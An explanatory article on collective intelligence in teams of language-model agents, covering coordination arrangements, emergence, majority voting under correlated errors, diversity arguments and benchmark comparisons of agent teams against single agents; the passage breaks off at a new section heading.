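# Collective intelligence in multi-agent AI systems and the case for decentralised AI

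## What do collective intelligence, emergence and decentralised AI mean?

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, measured against what its members achieve alone. The usual examples are ant colonies, markets and scientific communities. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to groups of AI systems, now mostly teams of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A team may divide a task, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Researchers disagree about how often a team achieves something that one model with the same resources could not.

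Decentralised AI is a looser term. People use it for AI systems that organise their work without a leader, for the training of models on scattered machines, and for AI that no single company or government controls. Arguments often combine these meanings, but each can apply without the others. For example, a company can own a leaderless group of thousands of AI systems, and a single model can be free for anyone to download. Collective intelligence and decentralised AI both bear on oversight, which is people's ability to see what AI systems do, judge it, correct it and hold someone responsible.

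### Agents and how they share work

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents more briefly as models "using tools in a loop". *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*(*t*), which begins with the task. A decision function π, which the language model supplies, turns that history into an action, *a*(*t*) = π(*h*(*t*)), such as a web search. The environment returns an observation *o*(*t*), such as a list of search results, and the agent adds the action and observation to its history before the next step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the software cuts off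 any history that exceeds the limit.

By this definition, an agent that criticises and revises its own draft is still one agent, because all its reasoning runs through a single loop. A multi-agent system has at least two agents that work on a task and whose outputs or messages affect one another or a common result. A swarm is a large multi-agent system, with dozens to thousands of agents that are often copies of one model. Copies count as separate agents because each has its own history and so may have read different things.

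The most direct way for agents to work together is to send messages, which add text written by one agent to another's history. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, a lead agent receives the user's question, draws up a plan and saves it outside its context window so that the plan survives if the window overflows. It then creates subagents, which search the web at the same time, each on its own part of the question, and send back their findings. The lead agent then either creates more subagents or writes the answer, and a final agent adds citations. The lead agent is an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, assigns it to others and combines their results. In the version Anthropic described in 2025, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent had to wait for a whole batch to finish before continuing.

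Agents can also work together through shared files, with hardly any messages. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent had its own copy of the code. To claim a job, it wrote a small text file, a "lock", into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. The agent did the work, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and removed the lock. There was no orchestrator, but Carlini designed much of how the team worked, writing the tests the agents used to check their progress and giving some of them standing jobs such as removing duplicate code.

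Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing what the agents do). The compiler team had a good deal of coordination and very little communication.

### Four arrangements, with one task

Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into four arrangements by who can send messages to whom. A small task that shows how they differ is for three agents to list the board members of three companies and say whether anyone sits on two of the boards.

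In the **independent** arrangement, each agent attempts the whole question without seeing the others' work, and a final step merges their answers. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, this step only joins the answers, without comparing them or taking a vote. If one agent has relied on an outdated list, the outdated names therefore go into the result beside the correct ones.

With an **orchestrator** (Kim and colleagues call this arrangement centralised), a fourth agent assigns each worker one company, and the workers report only to that agent. The orchestrator compares the three lists, finds the same name on two of them, and can send a worker back to check whether it belongs to one person or two. All the checking depends on the orchestrator, so a mistake there affects everything, and the workers may sit idle while it reads.

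In the **peer-to-peer** arrangement, which is decentralised coordination in the strict sense, nobody assigns the work, and every agent can message every other. The three agents exchange their lists, question the entries that differ and revise over several rounds, until they agree or reach the round limit. Two other agents can now catch an outdated name in one agent's list, though they may also persuade that agent to drop a correct one.

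The **hybrid** arrangement keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers. The orchestrator still assigns the companies, but the agent that reads about the first company can tell its neighbour directly that a director has just moved to the second.

The arrangements also differ in how many calls to the language model they need. If each of *n* agents takes up to *k* steps, the independent arrangement needs about *nk* calls, plus one for the merger. An orchestrator that runs *r* rounds needs about *rnk* calls plus its own, and a debate of *d* rounds needs about *dnk*. The number of possible conversations among peers grows even faster with *n*. It is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or 3 for three agents and 120 for sixteen, whereas an orchestrator with sixteen workers has only sixteen links. None of the four arrangements is best for every task, and in the experiments of Kim and colleagues,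 teams did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others.

Two other designs look similar from the outside. In an ensemble, several models, or one model run several times, answer the same question separately, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote picks the final answer. The members don't need tools or a loop. The independent arrangement is close to an ensemble, and Kim and colleagues included it for that reason, to show how much a team gains from parallel attempts when its agents don't communicate.

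Despite its name, a mixture-of-experts model is a single model. Some of its layers contain several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component saves computation by sending each fragment of text through only a few of them. The experts and the router learn together in one training run. The experts are not agents, because they have no history of their own, use no tools and write no messages. An agent in any of the four arrangements may run on such a model and still counts as one agent.

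### Emergence

Emergence occurs when the interaction of a group's members gives the group a property that no member has. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Emergent Properties* (2020) describes the general idea as a combination of dependence on the parts and autonomy from them. For example, a tornado can't exist without the dust and air that compose it, but a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics.

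The definition's mention of interaction matters because without it "emergence" would cover almost everything. Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, uses "nominal emergence" for any case in which a whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have, such as the fluidity of a cup of water, which a single molecule lacks. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that on such a definition filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties too. Similarly, three agents that each look up one company cover three companies together, but explaining this doesn't require a theory of emergence.

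Philosophers therefore distinguish a weak sense of emergence from a strong one. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their interactions, but the interactions are so complex that the property is hard to predict. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. These rules contain nothing about movement, yet from the right starting position a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Anyone can explain the glider's movement afterwards by applying the rules cell by cell.

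Bedau and Chalmers explain weak emergence differently. For Chalmers, a result is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level rules. In an early essay attached to his paper, he calls emergence a psychological property, which depends partly on the observer. For Bedau, a property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts only in a certain complicated way, typically by simulating the system step by step. If surprise is the test, a behaviour of AI agents stops being emergent once engineers have learned to expect it, whereas on Bedau's account it stays emergent until someone finds a simpler derivation.

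A strongly emergent property is one that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

Claims about what groups of AI agents can do need only the weak sense of emergence. The agents are programs, and what a group of them does follows from the models' parameters, the instructions, the random draws by which a model picks its words, and whatever the tools and the outside world send back. Someone who had recorded all of this could replay the run and trace how the result came about. The replay might be enormous and have no short explanation, as Bedau's definition leads one to expect. Anthropic uses the word in this everyday sense when it reports that its agents show emergent behaviours, "which arise without specific programming".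 Its example is that a small change to the lead agent can unpredictably alter how the subagents behave. Engineers may not foresee such effects, but explaining them requires no new law of nature.

Emergence can also make a group perform worse. When the compiler team reached the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes. This deadlock was emergent because it arose from the agents' interaction and could not have happened to an agent working alone.

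### New capability and greater speed

A team of agents may do something that a single agent cannot do at all, or it may do the same work faster. It is often unclear from reports of success which of these happened. Anthropic reported a gain in speed when it cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by having the lead agent start three to five subagents at once and each subagent use several tools at once. In another of its examples, a team found the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, while a single agent failed with what Anthropic calls "slow, sequential searches". The single agent might have succeeded with more time, or it might have lost track of the task as results filled its context window. The team's success would be a new capability only in the second case.

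The way to find out is an equal-budget comparison, in which one agent and a team get the same amount of computation. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure for it that they call collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ(M) / Φ(S)

Φ(M) is the team's performance and Φ(S) is the best a single agent can reach with the same total budget. If the team solves 60 of 100 problems and the single agent solves 50, Γ, the ratio of the two, is 1.2. A value above 1 suggests that working together has added something beyond the extra computation, and a value of 1 or less means that a single agent would have used the budget at least as well. Fan and colleagues let Φ measure accuracy, coverage or efficiency, depending on the task, and this choice strongly affects how to interpret Γ. If faster completion raises Φ, for example, Γ could exceed 1 even when the team can do nothing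 that a single agent can't.

They also treat Γ = 1 as the boundary of emergence, which ties the word to performance more closely than the philosophers do. The deadlocked compiler team is a reason to distinguish emergence from performance. Other researchers look for emergence with statistical measures of synergy, which is information about an outcome that the members hold jointly but none holds alone.

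Using several agents at once saves time only if the work can be divided among them. While the compiler still failed hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the kernel was a single large job, and 16 agents made no more progress than one would have. Carlini worked around this by using an established compiler for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest, so that different agents found different bugs. The finished compiler could build a working kernel. Carlini does not compare the team with one agent working through the same number of sessions in turn. He also reports that earlier Claude models had not been able to compile any large project, so the result is partly due to a better model.

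### Three senses of "decentralised"

**Decentralised coordination** means that agents organise their work among themselves, without an orchestrator. **Decentralised training** means training one model on machines in many places joined by ordinary networks, instead of the usual data centres with very fast connections. Running the finished model can also be centralised or spread across many places. **Decentralised control** means that no single party can decide alone how a model is built, used or withdrawn. An important example is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

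Coordination depends on software design, training on engineering and geography, and control on ownership and power. Each can be centralised or decentralised independently of the others, which gives eight combinations. The first row of the table lists systems that exist, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Training | Control | With an orchestrator | Without an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
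| Data centres | One party | Anthropic's Research feature | Carlini's 16 compiler-writing agents |
| Data centres | Many parties | A hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs a lead agent with subagents on its own computers | Agents of many owners, all running that same model, bargain with one another online |
| Scattered machines | One party | A company trains a model on rented machines around the world, keeps the parameters secret and sells an orchestrated research tool | The same company sets a thousand copies of the model to work on one shared code base |
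| Scattered machines | Many parties | Volunteers train a model over the internet and publish it, and one of them runs it with a lead agent | The volunteers' own agents share out work among themselves |

The top right-hand cell is the easiest to overlook when a system is called "decentralised". None of the compiler's 16 agents was in charge, but one company had made the model they all ran on and could have stopped them at any time. In the opposite case, a person who runs one open-weight model on a laptop has no group of agents to coordinate, but the company that trained the model cannot take it back.

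Control also comes in degrees. A company that trains a model by itself and then publishes the parameters can no longer decide who uses the model or withdraw it, but it alone decided what went into the training.

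## Why might a group of AI systems do more than its best member?

A group of AI systems can do better than its best member by voting, searching in more places, dividing the work, checking one another, or holding more information across their separate working memories than one agent could hold in its own. Each of these methods works only under certain conditions. Language models have the most trouble meeting the condition that members make different mistakes.

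### Voting

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an odd number of voters, *n*, each choose one. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and the voters are independent, so that knowing one of them is wrong gives no clue about whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is

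P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. For three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the probability is 0.216 that all three are right and 0.432 that exactly two are, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Under the theorem, as the group grows, P rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below it.

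| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem compares the majority with a typical member, and in a mixed group the best member may do better than the majority. If one voter is right 90% of the time and ten others are right 60% of the time, the majority of the eleven is right about 81% of the time. The group would do better to let the best voter decide, provided it knew who that was.

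### Shared mistakes

Voters who learned from the same sources tend to be wrong about the same things. The correlation ρ between two voters' records of right and wrong answers measures this. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if their records are identical. When voters are independent, the share of them who are right varies from question to question with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The vote is then only as steady as that of a smaller independent group:

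effective number of voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 voters and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective number of independent voters is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

The effective number measures how steady the vote is, but a steady vote can still be wrong. *Odds Law* also proves that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which most members tend to be wrong. For example, each voter might be right 70% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth, which contains a trap. A very large group will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the traps wrong. Its accuracy approaches 90%, compared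 with 66% for a single voter, but adding more voters can't raise it above 90%.

Researchers have found that language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

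Asking one model repeatedly gives even less variety. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject each of 1,557 items, such as factual claims and computer programs, four times. They assumed each vote reflects a hidden score and estimated the correlation between these scores, which is higher than the correlation between the votes. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated answers from one model, and a majority of three such answers was barely better than a single one. The average was about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families.

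Under their model, the error rate of an unlimited committee is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is now the correlation between the hidden scores. If each member is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the committee is still wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit and shows that, when the members are alike and the two answers equally likely, no other way of combining the votes beats a majority.

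Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting. The panel reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

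People disagree strongly about a third of Kohli's items, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings that most people rejected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number of judges was also about two when they had to pick the better of two responses. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may behave differently, but the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors gives little reason to expect more variety from them.

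A majority vote is sometimes more accurate than every member of the group. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings. All three use the same model, but each receives its input in a different form, so they tend to make different errors. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. Giving members different input may therefore add more variety than adding members.

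### Wider search

Several agents can try different approaches to a problem, and the group needs only one of them to succeed. If each attempt has a 20% chance and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance that at least one works. The group benefits only if it can recognise the successful attempt. Recognising it is easy when a program passes its tests or a key opens a lock, but difficult when the only evidence is that an answer looks convincing.

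*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can miss a correct answer that at least one model in the group chose. At least one of 15 models chose the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote did so on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The more the merrier?* similarly finds that large groups of people may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

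Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument for wider search in a 2004 paper, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Their model has a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one solution is better than all the others. An agent is a rule that takes any starting solution and returns one at least as good, and applying the rule a second time changes nothing. When one agent in a team gets stuck at a solution, another starts from there, and the team stops when no agent can improve the result.

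The theorem has three main assumptions:

- From some starting point, each agent gets stuck before it reaches the best solution.
- At every solution except the best one, at least one agent can find an improvement.
- One agent is better on average than every other.

Suppose a large pool of agents is drawn at random, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, for suitable pool and team sizes, a team drawn at random will outperform a team of the same size consisting of the individually best agents in the pool.

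The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), uses a die to explain why a random team can outperform a team of the best agents. Each face stands for one of six agents. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, which by assumption always find the best solution together. Ten thousand rolls almost certainly produce more than fifty copies of the best agent, so a team of the best fifty consists entirely of those copies. They all get stuck in the same places, so the team does no better than one of them.

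Thompson objects that this is hardly more than a restatement of the assumptions. She also finds that the theorem is false as printed, because it omits the condition that every solution must have a different value. Without that condition, agents can move between equally good solutions without ever improving. She rejects Page's suggestion that employers could apply the result when choosing staff, since the proof requires many exact copies of each candidate.

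Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which agents look for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each agent tries jumps of three fixed lengths, chosen from 1 to 20, which allows 6,840 different agents. Ten random agents did better as a team than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but disputed the explanation. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams, and she concluded that the benefit came from randomness. She adds that a program could solve the problem by checking all 2,000 values.

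Later defences rely more on the mechanism in the simulation than on the theorem. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes how diverse searchers set off in different directions, so they seldom all get stuck in the same place, while the best individual searchers tend to use similar methods. On this account, random groups should be more varied than expert groups when the problem has many misleading local peaks and many search methods are available. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* treats the model as one case of a wider principle that groups benefit from staying diverse for a while before they settle on a solution.

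These defences support a conditional claim but don't refute Thompson's criticism of the theorem, and the conditions don't always hold. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that diversity has mattered more than ability in earlier research on estimating quantities, while ability has tended to matter more on difficult technical and mathematical problems. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared relays with groups whose members work separately and then choose their best solution. They found that the better method depends on the members' skill and the complexity of the problem.

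The assumption that Thompson found most artificial for people fits AI teams fairly well, because developers can copy an agent as often as they like. The copies don't behave quite identically, since a model's output is partly random, but Li and Hai's results suggest that they come close on simple judgements. Adding a weaker but different agent to such a team may help more than adding another copy of the strongest one.

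### Division of labour

A team can also give each member a different part of the task. This works when the parts depend little on one another and someone can combine the results. If nine hours of a ten-hour job can be split evenly among nine agents and the last hour can't be split, the team finishes in two hours. Adding more agents can never bring the time below one hour. The agents also have to exchange messages and keep their work consistent, and Fan and colleagues warn that this overhead often grows faster than the benefits as tasks become more complex.

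Dividing the work saves time even if the members are identical. But members usually need different abilities or knowledge to achieve something that none of them could achieve alone. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) used simulations to study how a network should arrange the two. Members with different abilities did best when mixed together. Placing members with similar knowledge next to one another worked better in the long run, because it stopped the whole network from becoming uniform. Copies of one model have the same abilities but may have read different documents. If the simulations carry over to AI teams, letting every agent immediately share everything it finds could be a mistake.

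Dividing a task also creates more places for it to fail. If ten agents each do one part correctly 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten parts are correct only about 60% of the time. The team needs some way to find faulty parts.

### Mutual checking

One agent can check another's work. If an agent gives wrong answers 20% of the time and a checker misses 20% of those errors, only 4% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60% of the errors, the figure rises to 12%. A good checker also has to recognise correct answers, because rejecting them creates more work.

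Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark those of other models. The marker overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. This is close to a worst case for checking, because the marker could only compare answers with its own. A checker that can run a program or look up a source doesn't need to have the correct answer already.

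A system with several checkers needs a rule for how many must approve an answer. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* reports that when two classifiers had to agree, 93% of the speakers they identified as members of the public were identified correctly. With a different pair, where a positive result from either classifier was enough, the method found 85% of the public speakers, the highest share of any method. The more harm a false approval would do compared with a false rejection, the more approvals the rule should require. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold this way, and allowing for correlated errors, reduced the losses from mistakes by about 16% compared with a simple majority. More than four fifths of that reduction came from taking into account the harm done by each kind of mistake.

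Agents can also check one another by debating, as in the peer-to-peer arrangement, but they may simply come to agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the variety of answers in teams of up to 30 agents, using fairly small models. On difficult arithmetic problems, a team of 30 that debated gave about as much variety as 1.8 independent agents. When each agent saw and revised only its own earlier answer, the figure was about six. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents produced hardly more variety than one, mainly because they had agreed from the start.

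Less variety would be acceptable if the agents were converging on the truth, and to some extent they were. In the arithmetic debates, more agents changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But agents improved about as much when they reconsidered their own answers, or when they saw answers to unrelated problems instead of the other agents' answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that, in teams of identical models, the gain comes from reconsidering and depends little on what the other agents wrote. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on how much independent evidence a team could provide.

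### Separate working memories

Each agent has its own context window, so a team can work with more text than one agent can take in. For example, a collection of documents might be a million tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), while a model's window holds 200,000. Five agents can each read a fifth of the collection and send a 2,000-token report to an orchestrator, which then has only 10,000 tokens to read. Separate windows also keep the details of one subtask from interfering with another.

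This works only if the short reports contain what the orchestrator needs. That is fairly easy if the question is whether any document mentions a certain name. It is much harder if a remark in one document matters only because of a figure in another, since the agent reading each document may see no reason to report what it read. An agent that could fit all the documents into one context window would not have this problem.

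Passing reports along a chain makes the loss worse. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) describes accuracy on yes-or-no questions by bias, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Each message multiplies the bias by a reliability γ, which is at most 1 and is higher for longer messages. If γ is 0.9, an answer that starts at 90% accuracy falls to about 74% after five hand-offs, unless an agent on the way adds new evidence.

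However, the longer the messages are, the fewer an orchestrator can read. With a context window of *W* tokens, it can read at most *W*/*m* messages of *m* tokens each. A bigger team needs a hierarchy, in which small groups report to intermediate agents, which report to others above them. Liu and colleagues stress that a hierarchy is only a workaround for this limit, because a single reader who could see every message would do at least as well.

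### More agents or a stronger one

All these mechanisms use computation that could have gone to a single agent. Liu and colleagues use their model to work out when a team makes better use of a fixed amount of computation. A single agent with an amount of computation *x* has a bias proportional to *x*^β, where the scaling exponent β measures how much the agent gains from extra computation, such as longer reasoning. Doubling the computation raises the bias by about 15% if β is 0.2 and by about 41% if β is 0.5.

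The team is a hierarchy in which every agent at the bottom votes on the same question. Groups of *b* agents send their votes to a node, which takes the majority and passes it upwards. When the votes are only slightly better than guesses, each layer multiplies the bias by

α = γ × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × *g*(*b*)]

Here *g*(*b*) is the improvement from a majority of *b* independent votes, which is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. The correlation ρ is the probability that the whole group casts a single shared vote, in which case taking a majority brings no improvement. If α is 1 or less, the bias shrinks at every layer and the output of a deep hierarchy approaches a random guess. If α is above 1, the bias grows with the number of agents *N* in proportion to *N*^*s*, where *s* = log α / log *b*. The team can overtake the single agent when *s* is greater than β, meaning that performance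 rises faster with extra agents than with extra computation for one agent.

The table works through some invented values for groups of five, with β at 0.2.

| Message reliability γ | Correlation ρ | Gain per layer α | Exponent *s* | Better use of a large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.88 | 0.39 | More agents |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.26 | More agents |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.16 | One stronger agent |
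| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.86 | Below 0 | One stronger agent |

In the third row, the team still improves as it grows, but the single agent improves faster. In the fourth row, the messages lose so much information that adding layers makes the team worse.

Even when *s* is greater than β, the computation budget must be large enough to cover communication. The best plan gives each agent β/(*s* − β) times as much computation for its own work as it uses for communication. In the first row of the table, each agent should use about as much computation on its own work as on messages. In the second row, it should use about three times as much, which means fewer and stronger agents for the same budget. Liu and colleagues also prove that *s* can never exceed one half in this kind of hierarchy. If a single agent's β is one half or more, as it may be on tasks where longer reasoning helps a great deal, adding voters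 can't outperform it.

The formulas apply while votes are weak, and the team's progress levels off as its accuracy rises. Liu and colleagues ran simulations only under the model's own assumptions, and they present the model as a guide to which constraint is limiting a team, not as a source of precise predictions. The model covers majority votes on a single yes-or-no answer, so teams that exchange richer messages or mix different agents could do better than it allows.

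The model's assumption that shared failures in each group are independent of those in every other group is too favourable to teams. Under this assumption, a deep enough hierarchy with perfect messages becomes almost certain to be right whenever ρ is below 1. But copies of one model are likely to share a blind spot across the whole hierarchy, in which case the error floor in Li and Hai's model applies however many layers the team has.

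## Do teams of agents beat one agent that has the same computing budget?

In comparisons so far, a single agent with about as much computation as a team has done at least as well on most tasks. Teams have clearly won on some work that divides into separate parts, such as financial research, but several of the winning teams also used more computation than the single agent.

### Why early results favoured teams

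Two early designs, multi-agent debate and mixture-of-agents, made teams of language models popular. Multi-agent debate uses the peer-to-peer arrangement. In mixture-of-agents, several models, often from different companies, answer a question, and another model reads all the answers and combines them. Developers of such systems reported gains over a single model, but the single model had often answered only once, while a team of *K* agents that works for *T* rounds makes about *KT* calls to a model.

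Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers from one model would cost as much as a debate. If every agent reads the others' latest messages before each round after the first, the number is

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary call (prompt plus answer). With a prompt of 600 tokens and an answer of 200, *r* is 0.25. A debate among five agents over three rounds then uses as many tokens as 15 + 10 = 25 ordinary calls. A fair comparison is one model answering 25 times, with the final answer chosen by majority vote.

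An experiment by Choi and colleagues, which PACE reanalyses, shows how much the verdict on debate depends on what it is compared with. On average over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A majority vote over the answers the five debaters gave before reading one another's was right 74.7% of the time. Debate therefore beat a single answer by 4.5 percentage points, but the discussion itself made the result about 3 points worse than the vote.

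### Six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues went beyond question answering and tested agents on tasks that require tools and many steps. They compared a single agent with all four team arrangements: independent, orchestrated, peer-to-peer and hybrid. Their preprint appeared in December 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*. The expanded preprint covers 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. It includes nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks. The total is 260 rather than 270 because Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks.

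The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

| Task | Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Finance Agent | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | Workbench | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 44% | 51% |
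| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | PlanCraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

In financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team led by an orchestrator. The single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and covered too little material. In the team, one agent studied regulatory news, another the filings and a third the effects on the business, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

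On PlanCraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% for independent agents, and every other team arrangement also did worse. To make a stone wall, for example, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Only the third agent had a useful job, because looking up the recipe was quick and every agent could already see the inventory.

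Peer-to-peer teams did best on web research, with 34.7%, and on office tasks, with 66.4%. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%, but the change varied widely between tasks.

Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same budget. They capped the total number of steps, so each team member got fewer steps than the single agent, and they report that each arrangement averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. However, they also report that independent agents took 58% more turns than a single agent, orchestrated teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more, which they equate with 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. The budgets were therefore only roughly equal. The extra turns can't explain why teams did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, but they may explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis.

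### The 45% threshold

To predict when a team helps, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that estimates success from properties of the model, the task and the team. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is positive when a single agent does badly and falls to zero when *P* is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above this saturation threshold, more agents tend to make the result worse, because coordination costs something and there is less left to improve.

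The 45% threshold is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and a different value would move the threshold. The second number was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for all 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. The single agent's success rate by itself was the most robust term. Kim and colleagues take this to confirm the threshold, but it shows only that configurations do better on tasks that are easier for one agent.

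The threshold fit 94% of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but some results don't follow it. Peer-to-peer teams gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and orchestrated teams lost on command-line work, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time.

The full regression explains about 37% of the variation among configurations that Kim and colleagues held back to test it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little to the prediction. The full regression is better at ranking the arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from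 the same six benchmarks, though, and predicting success rates on an entirely new kind of task is harder.

There are other reasons for caution. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so its success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The models date from 2025, the teams had at most nine members, and none of the models was trained specifically to cooperate.

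### Two measures of error

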